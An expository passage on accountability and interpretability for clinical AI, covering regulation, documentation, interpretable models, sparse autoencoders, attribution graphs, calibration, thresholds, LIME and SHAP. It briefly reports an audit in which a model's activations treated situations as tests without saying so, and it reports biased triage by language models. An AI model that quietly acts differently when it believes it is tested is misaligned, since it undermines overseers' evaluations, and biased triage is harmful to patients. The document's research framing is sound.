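Neither side had much evidence about what the cards did. The agency relied on an absence of evidence after less than a year, and hospital committees do not usually publish their reasons for turning a product down. Its claim about busy clinicians came from a letter sent about three months after the requirement began by the EHR Association, the trade group of the companies that had to write the cards. On the other side, the California letter shows that hospitals want this information but does not name one that rejected or corrected a tool because of a card. Epic overhauled its sepsis model more than two years before the cards arrived, after outside researchers had tested it, which gives the agency some support. But those researchers worked at a large university hospital, and most hospitals have less data and fewer staff for such a test.

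ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives its main effective date as December 28, 2026. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. However, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it abolished the source attributes and the risk management duty completely. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label, and that the agency's final reasons included the view that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

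Some of those comments pointed out that the label was mainly for hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams rather than for doctors on shift. These teams could ask for it before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the results. This seems right, and it weakens the agency's point about busy clinicians, but not its point that there was no trace of administrators using the label either. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A large hospital group may manage that, but a small hospital that gets both its records system and its models from one supplier has less bargaining power.

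### What complete documentation leaves out

Suppose the developer discloses everything and the hospital's log is perfect. Suppose also that the training data included thousands of women in their sixties recovering from bowel surgery, the label was sound, and every value that went into the model at a quarter past three was correct. The daughter's expert could then rule out many failures, but still could not tell whether the 41 came mostly from the heart rate, the blood result or an order for a culture. Documentation shows what a model could have learned from its data and what values it received for this patient, but not how it combined them.

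The X-ray cases have the same limit. A pneumonia rate of 34% at one hospital and 1% at another shows that recognising the hospital could help a network predict pneumonia, but not that the network did so, let alone for a particular patient. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues had to probe their trained networks with methods that attribute an output to parts of the input. Leaving a variable out also doesn't ensure that the output is unrelated to it. The care-needs software never received a patient's race, but its scores still differed by race because the costs did.

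This gap matters most to the doctor who relied on the score as evidence about one woman. It matters less for judging the developer's conduct. A company that chose cost as its label can explain and justify that choice even if no one can trace an individual score, and a forum can judge the choice on the evidence available at the time.

### When nobody outside the company knows the training data

Even the developer's part of the account is hard to get when a tool uses a large language model. The companies that build the leading models usually describe their training data only in broad terms, such as public web pages and licensed material. A vendor that builds a hospital tool on one of these models may know no more about that data than the hospital does. Neither can check whether the training text included a withdrawn guideline or a retracted trial. They also can't be sure that the model hadn't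 seen a medical test's questions during training, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Full disclosure would help less with a language model than with the sepsis model. Nobody can read trillions of words, and there is no single clinical label to examine, because the model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text. Companies could still usefully disclose narrower facts, such as the date the data end, the medical sources they deliberately included, and any patient records or clinicians' ratings they later used to adjust the model.

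The hospital can account much better for what goes into the model when a doctor uses it. If the doctor asks about the woman's fever, the inputs are the doctor's question, the vendor's standing instructions, whatever parts of the patient's record the software attached and any guidelines it retrieved. A hospital can save all of these and the model version. Investigators could then discover, for instance, that the software never gave the model the patient's allergy information.

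Testers can also change an input and see whether the output changes. The California letter describes a study led by the Cedars-Sinai medical centre that gave language models psychiatric cases with and without the patient's race. Two models suggested medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only when the case did not state the patient's race. Another suggested guardianship for patients with depression when the case did state it. The study attributed the bias to the text the models had learned from, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check this unless the companies disclose the text. Even without knowing the cause, a hospital can run the same test on its own tool before any doctor uses it.

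## Can the model's internal processing be read directly?

The hospital could read the calculation behind the woman's score of 41 if it had bought a model simple enough to follow. If its model is opaque, researchers can try to work out what its parts do.

### One curve per variable

A generalised additive model keeps each variable's contribution separate. If p is the risk of sepsis and x₁ to xₖ are inputs such as heart rate and temperature, the model is

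log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The left side is the log-odds, a way of writing a probability that lets contributions add up. The baseline b is the same for every patient, and each f is a curve that the training program fits to past records. These curves can bend, unlike the straight lines in an ordinary logistic regression, so a very low temperature and a very high one can both raise the risk.

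Suppose the invented hospital had bought a model of this kind with four inputs. Its entire calculation for the woman might look like this:

| Contribution to the log-odds | At 2.00 | At 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Heart rate | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Lactate | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Temperature | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| Risk of sepsis | 4% | 38% |

The total rose by 2.6, and the lactate result accounts for exactly half of that. The table is the model's own arithmetic, so the doctor can be sure it is faithful to the model.

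A purely additive model cannot represent the fact that a fast heart rate matters more in an old patient than in a young one. Developers can add terms for pairs of variables, which they draw as small heat maps, but each extra term gives people more to read. A hospital committee could inspect a model with 200 curves and 50 heat maps if it had a week, but a doctor treating a patient would hardly have time to.

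### The asthma finding

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program learned readable if-then rules from the same data, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they worked out where the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death came from. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced it. The researchers chose a logistic regression over the neural network because nobody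 could tell what else the network had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They built an additive model with some paired terms from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it also scored asthma as lowering the risk. This time anyone could see the error on a graph, and an expert could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. The model ranked patients about as well as a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that nobody can read. The additive model scored 0.86 and the random forest 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

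Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on them. This is a strong argument for reading a model before using it, but whether reading reveals an error depends on what the reader knows. The asthma curve stood out because every doctor knows what asthma does to the lungs. A similar error about an unfamiliar blood test might look like a discovery. The graph also has no information about intensive care, so someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients had to explain the curve.

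### Named concepts for images

Additive models work well when each input means something on its own, as a heart rate does, but they suit X-rays less well because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed a way round this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In one of their examples, a neural network takes a knee X-ray and estimates a set of findings that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second stage then grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. If the network has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes.

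A concept's score may carry information about more than the concept it is named for. The network usually passes on a number such as 0.83, and nothing in training forces the difference between 0.83 and 0.86 to reflect bone spurs. If X-rays from one clinic tend to show worse arthritis, the network can learn to raise the bone-spur score slightly for that clinic's images, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. A developer can limit it by rounding each concept to yes or no, but this usually reduces accuracy. Rounding also leaves the step from pixels to "bone spur" as opaque as any other neural network, and the radiologist can check that step only by looking at the X-ray herself.

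### Does readability cost accuracy?

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London wrote that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium works. London would therefore rather they ask whether a tool works than how it works.

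In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, as medical records often do. Simple models may even end up more accurate, because a team that can read its model notices faults in the data and fixes them in the next version. Rudin also considers after-the-fact explanations of black-box models inherently unreliable, and would allow such models in high-stakes decisions only when nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable one.

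In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable models even when they are somewhat less accurate. They point out that a model helps patients only through what clinicians do with it. People are more inclined to reject an algorithm they find opaque, even after watching it perform well, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors use sensibly could save more lives than a more accurate one they ignore. Some tasks also don't need great accuracy. A pathologist in one of the studies they cite wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologist would examine anyway. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits, and object only to putting accuracy first in every case.

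Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's claim that a less accurate model may produce better outcomes is a prediction about behaviour, and they don't cite a trial in which this happened. They also suggest that developers should cater to clinicians' preference for readable models even if that preference is a prejudice. That makes sense for a product launching next year, but training might change the preference, and patients may not share it. Hatherley et al. mention a study of citizens' juries whose members cared less about interpretability in health care than in other fields.

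How much accuracy an interpretable model loses, if any, depends on the data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, and found no strict trade-off after 68,500 training runs. This supports Rudin's argument, although benchmark datasets are tidier than continuous ward data. The comparison of Epic's old and new sepsis models can't settle the question either, because it didn't include an additive model.

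A concept bottleneck can even improve a model's performance on images. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built concept bottlenecks for chest X-rays and skin photographs from findings described in medical textbooks and research papers. On datasets with a built-in shortcut, such as a link between the patient's sex and the diagnosis, these models outperformed ordinary fine-tuned networks by 32.4% on average, presumably because the textbook concepts made the shortcut harder to use. A developer whose test images contain the same shortcut as the training images would see less of this advantage and might wrongly conclude that the opaque network was better.

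Whether a language model's processing can be read directly depends on whether the model classifies text or writes it. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, found that language models with a layer of named concepts classified text about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. But a simple readable model, such as a points table, can't write several paragraphs of advice on a fever. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts that a decision tree can't replace a language model, and proposes using a readable model for the reasoning step. A language model would first turn a case into values for named variables. A Bayesian network would then reason from those values and flag any that contradict each other. The network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, which experts would have approved in advance. A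 language model would write up the result, and a patient could challenge a particular link in the diagram.

Leonelli illustrates this with a claim for welfare benefits and reports no test of it. Leonelli also acknowledges that the step from free text to variables is the least certain part of the design. If the language model misreads "no known allergies" in the woman's notes, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from a false input. The difficulty is much the same as with the knee X-rays, where a readable second stage depended on an unreadable first one.

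### Taking a trained network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. For each word or word fragment, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some of these are the outputs of individual neurons, the network's simple calculating units. Interpreting neurons one at a time long seemed hopeless, because a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

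A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate those patterns. Given a list of activations x, it computes a much longer list of features f and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises having many features switched on at once. In the resulting list, almost every entry is zero for any given word. Researchers then read the passages of text that switch a feature on most strongly and guess what the feature represents. If the passages all concern high blood pressure, for example, they label the feature "high blood pressure".

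An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons. For each question they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between this stand-in and the real model. They then calculated how strongly each active feature pushed later ones up or down, deleted the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by suppressing a group of features in the real model and observing the effect on the answer.

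### A diagnosis inside a language model

One question described a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and its most likely answer was disturbed vision.

Disturbed vision is a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features associated with preeclampsia were active even though the question never used that word. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision. Features for a rival diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely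 answer changed to a loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer.

Most of the computation remained unexplained, however. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They took the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, as given. They also deliberately chose a textbook case.

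The model's processing was harder to interpret in a less clear-cut case, that of a 45-year-old man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Its features for heart failure were clearly linked to his symptoms, but its features for a possible heart attack were only weakly linked to them. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced its choice, which a doctor would want to know.

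The stand-in is also an approximation, so some of the doubts about post-hoc explanations apply to this method too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. But researchers can check an attribution graph against the real model, as they did in the preeclampsia experiment.

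Fewer people have applied these tools to medical systems. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split an image network's activations on chest X-rays into features, gave each feature a radiological description, and assembled written reports from the descriptions. The reports scored competitively with those from leading systems. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to "incarceration". Increasing the feature's activation made the model rate a patient as more likely to become belligerent. Adjusting the feature reduced bias in simple tests but helped little in realistic clinical tasks. An auditor could therefore use such a tool to find a bad association even if nobody yet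 knows how to remove it.

### Back to single neurons

During 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons described its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did, and they traced circuits through those neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. If that is right, investigators can study the network directly, without a substitute such as a sparse autoencoder.

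The case for reading neurons directly has since become stronger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron added "John" for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them.

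A large model might consist entirely of parts that a person can understand and still use too many of them at once for that person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

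For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks completely. The team has since scaled back this ambition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As part of its new work, the Anthropic team tries to establish what was happening inside a model when it did something it should not have, and what prompted the behaviour. The team developed this analysis for incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems, but a hospital inquiry would want much the same analysis.

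One newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to write the descriptions and a third to rebuild the activations from them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model's activations sometimes represented the situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. A doctor could read these descriptions far more easily than a graph. However, training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones. A tribunal should therefore want similar independent confirmation before believing a description.

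### What could a doctor or a court do with a correct description?

Even if these methods improve until they can give a complete and correct account of any output, the doctor on the surgical ward would have little use for one at a quarter past three. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to verify it. A patient with suspected sepsis can't wait that long, so the table of four contributions would serve the doctor better.

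A court has months, so it could use a correct description of the model's internal processing to settle whether lactate really drove the score, or whether a language model had used the woman's allergy record before recommending a drug. Getting that description would be difficult because all of these methods require access to the network's internal numbers, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a company's model over the internet. The developer would then be investigating its own product and reporting the results to the court. The daughter has no way to contest those results unless an independent expert can repeat the work.

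A readable model could also change who is blamed for harm. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, imagine a well-validated model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. In one version the doctor cannot see the model's reasoning, and in the other the doctor fully understands it, including its faults. Yoon and colleagues argue that the second doctor is more accountable for the harm, so interpretability must matter to accountability. That seems right if the doctor really did understand the fault. But a hospital could abuse the argument by giving staff a readable model without the time or training to read it, then blaming them for missing a visible fault.

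Even when we read a model's computation correctly, we still have to judge whether the reasons in it are good. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three language models the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 6.7% of young women to the emergency room, compared with 96.7% of men of the same age. GPT-5.4-mini sent 6.7% of the women and 66.7% of the men, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sent none of the women and 23.3% of the men. The difference disappeared when the patients were 65.

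Wong traced most of the gap to the diagnosis. The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and to recommend an ordinary appointment. For the men, they still considered a tumour possible. A perfect attribution graph might show a path from "young woman" to that diagnosis to "see your doctor", and the first link would reflect a real fact about who gets the disease. The referral would still be wrong, because a common explanation for a headache doesn't make it less urgent to rule out a tumour.

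Knowing the reason does let people act. A neurologist can object to it, and a developer can change the system to judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis, as Wong recommends. A hospital that has seen the asthma curve in its pneumonia model, and still uses the model to decide who goes home, can't claim ignorance and has to explain why it didn't correct the curve.

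## What does an explanation of an output tell the clinician?

A doctor whose hospital uses an opaque model sees its output, usually a score and an alert, and perhaps a list of factors or a heat map, but has no curve to inspect. She needs to understand the output first, because reasons for a score of 0.60 are of little use if she doesn't know what 0.60 means.

### What does a score of 0.60 mean?

Suppose the invented hospital's sepsis model returned probabilities. Its scores would be calibrated if, of every 100 patients who scored 0.60, about 60 had sepsis. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. If the developer halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but about 60 of every 100 patients who scored 0.30 would have sepsis.

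*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes how overestimating risk can affect patients. An outside study tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million people in the United Kingdom. The NICE Framingham model ranked people by risk very slightly better than QRISK2 did (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham 206. A buyer who compared only the rankings would have chosen Framingham, and almost twice as many men would have been selected for treatment.

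Calibration often fails when a model is used in a new place. A model developed at a hospital with many sepsis cases will tend to overestimate patients' risk at a hospital with few. Checking calibration requires a graph of predicted against observed risk for a few hundred patients, yet developers often don't report it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, found that calibration is the performance measure most commonly omitted from studies of machine learning models. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures and recommends that every study report four things, including a calibration plot.

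A calibrated score can still be wrong for a particular kind of patient. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients who scored 0.60 are recovering from bowel surgery, which raises the heart rate for reasons unrelated to infection. If 6 of those 20 have sepsis and 54 of the other 80 do, the score matches the overall rate of 60%, but the risk for the surgical patients is only 30%. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of inputs a "utopic" goal. A hospital can still check calibration for a few large groups, and the doctor of the woman on the surgical ward would have learned more from that check than from any list of factors.

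### Where should the alert go off?

Let p be a patient's risk of sepsis, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a missed case. An alert does harm if the patient doesn't have sepsis, so its expected harm is (1 − p)F. Silence does harm if she does, so its expected harm is pM. The software should alert when silence is worse:

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a risk of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. Among ten patients with that risk, alerts would on average produce nine false alarms and catch one case, so the harm from the false alarms would equal the harm of missing that case.

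M is the extra harm of missing a case compared with catching it, since some patients do badly even when doctors act in time. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In the example, an estimated 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors detect, a difference of 80 percentage points. Needless surgery would seriously harm an estimated 5% of the women who had it. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of the women without cancer. The threshold with the fewest errors overall is 31%, but anyone who picks it assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a missed cancer is no worse than an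 unnecessary operation. At 31%, the model clears 85% of the women without cancer but catches only 88% of cancers.

Hospitals do choose thresholds by such statistical rules. The dialysis team at Chi Mei Medical Center chose its cut-off to balance sensitivity and specificity, and Liu and colleagues report that both came to 0.858. Even if the original scores were perfectly calibrated, a rescaled 0.50 on the dashboard would correspond to a true risk of about 36%, so a nurse who read it as an even chance would be wrong. The invented hospital has a similar problem with its threshold of 30. If its model's scores, like Epic's, aren't probabilities, the hospital can't apply the formula until it finds out what proportion of patients with a score of 30 actually have sepsis.

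The formula also needs values for F and M, and these are partly a matter of judgement. A hospital with few spare doctors may count a false alarm as more harmful, because it takes someone away from another patient. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme called PREDICT that leaves this judgement to the clinical team it will affect. The developers show the team how many alerts each possible threshold would produce, how many of them would be right and how many cases they would catch, and the team chooses the threshold. A record of that meeting would be a good part of an account, because it shows who decided and what they knew. An explanation of the score can't replace that record, because the factors behind a score of 0.41 are the same whether the hospital alerts at 0.10 or at 0.50.

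### A sepsis model with two inputs

A model small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what explanation methods compute. This invented example has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient's lactate is raised and whether anyone has ordered antibiotics. The hospital has 100 past patients for comparison.

| Signs | Model's score | Past patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 60 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.30 | 0 |
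| Antibiotic order only | 0.50 | 20 |
| Both | 0.60 | 20 |

The average score is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.28. Nobody in the records had a raised lactate without an antibiotic order, but the model would still score such a patient. A new patient has both a raised lactate and an antibiotic order and scores 0.60, and his doctor wants to know why.

### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

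Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works on any model, because it needs only the scores. To explain one patient's score, the software goes through these steps:

1. It describes the patient as a set of components that it can switch on or off, such as "raised lactate". In an image, the components are patches of similar pixels, and switching one off greys it out.
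2. It makes many altered copies of the patient by switching off components at random.
3. It runs every copy through the opaque model and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real patient.
5. It fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the copies' scores, with a limit on how many components the surrogate may use.

In symbols, f is the opaque model, g the surrogate, z an altered copy, and D its distance from the real patient. The software chooses g to minimise

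Σ exp(−D² / σ²) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where σ sets how quickly the weights shrink. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. In one of the examples Ribeiro and colleagues give, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

The two-input model allows only four versions of the new patient. Suppose LIME uses each once and gives the unaltered patient a weight of 1, the versions with one change ½ each, and the version with two changes ¼. The best-fitting surrogate is then

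g = 0.144 + 0.133 (if lactate is raised) + 0.333 (if there is an antibiotic order)

The doctor would see the antibiotic order ranked well above the lactate. For this patient the surrogate gives 0.611 instead of the model's 0.60, because a sum of separate effects can't fully describe a model in which each sign adds less when the other is present. If all four versions had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.15 and 0.35. They would change again if the software fitted the surrogate to log-odds instead of probabilities, an option that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses.

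A LIME coefficient therefore describes how the model's scores change among imaginary patients who resemble this one, by a definition of resemblance that someone chose. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model behaves too irregularly even among such similar patients, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and telling the user, which would be a useful addition to the nurse's screen.

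### SHAP divides up the difference from the average

The new patient's score is 0.32 above the average. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides that difference among the inputs. It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The software reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected score. Because the change can depend on what it has already revealed, it averages over every possible order. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

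φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. A model with 40 inputs has about 550 billion such sets, so in practice the software samples them or uses the model's structure. With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

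Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has three desirable properties: the credits and the average add up to the model's score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. But someone has to define v(S) before using the formula. A sepsis model can't run with the antibiotic order left blank, so the software has to fill in the unknown input from past patients, in one of two ways.

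The marginal version ignores the known inputs when it fills in the unknown ones. Of the 100 past patients, 40 had an antibiotic order, so it gives a patient known to have a raised lactate a 40% chance of an order. The conditional version uses only past patients who share the known inputs. All 20 patients with a raised lactate had an order, so it gives the same patient a 100% chance.

| What the software knows | Marginal expected score | Conditional expected score |
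|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Lactate is raised | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.60 |
| There is an antibiotic order | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52 | (0.50 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.55 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The marginal credits are

lactate: ½ [(0.42 − 0.28) + (0.60 − 0.52)] = ½ (0.14 + 0.08) = 0.11

order: ½ [(0.52 − 0.28) + (0.60 − 0.42)] = ½ (0.24 + 0.18) = 0.21

and the conditional credits are

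lactate: ½ [(0.60 − 0.28) + (0.60 − 0.55)] = ½ (0.32 + 0.05) = 0.185

order: ½ [(0.55 − 0.28) + (0.60 − 0.60)] = ½ (0.27 + 0.00) = 0.135

Both pairs add up to 0.32 and both are correct, but they rank the two inputs differently. In the conditional version, a raised lactate also shows that someone has ordered antibiotics, so the calculation attributes the order's effect to lactate.

### Which version should the doctor see?

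Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version but often computed the marginal one, because it is easier, and described it as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version is itself the right definition. In their example, a model copies its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. The conditional version gives the ignored input half the credit for the output.

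This happens with real data too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of inputs to explain, the conditional version gave it credit even though the model had never used it, while the marginal version gave it none. But the marginal version can run the model on patients who don't exist. In the two-input example, it relies on the score of 0.30 for a patient with a raised lactate and no order, and the hospital has no such patient to check that score against.

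Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on what the user wants to know. In a test with loan applications, changing the features that the marginal version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the conditional version ranked highest. In a simulated search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug, the conditional version found more of the right genes because it shared credit among genes that tend to vary together. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also treats the two versions as answers to different questions and says the choice is not settled. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used method for decision trees, use the marginal version by default.

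The doctor on the surgical ward probably wants to know whether the model's score reflects new evidence or a colleague's earlier suspicion. The marginal version is better for this because it puts the antibiotic order first, which shows her that the score partly repeats what a colleague already thought. The conditional version puts lactate first, so she might take a high score as independent laboratory evidence. An auditor looking for hidden racial bias might prefer the conditional version, since it can attribute part of the score to a patient's race even when the model receives only variables correlated with race.

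The screen, however, would probably show only "main factor: lactate" or "main factor: antibiotic order". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions. A hospital could borrow the idea and store each explanation with the version of SHAP and the past patients used for comparison. Without that record, an expert who recalculates the list for the daughter could get the opposite ranking and wrongly conclude that someone had falsified the original.

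### How heat maps mark an image

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described an early kind of saliency map for neural networks. If S is the network's score for pneumonia, the software calculates how fast S would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It then draws the size of that rate, ignoring its sign, as the pixel's brightness on the map:

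Mᵢⱼ = | ∂S / ∂Iᵢⱼ |

where Iᵢⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a small change would affect the score most. The map doesn't show whether the pixel currently counts for or against pneumonia, and a patch that matters a great deal can even look dark if the score has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it.

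Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with larger areas. Partway through an image network, the data take the form of a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern appears. For each grid Aᵏ, the software averages the rate at which the pneumonia score would change with the grid's values, and uses that average as a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

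L = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aᵏ )

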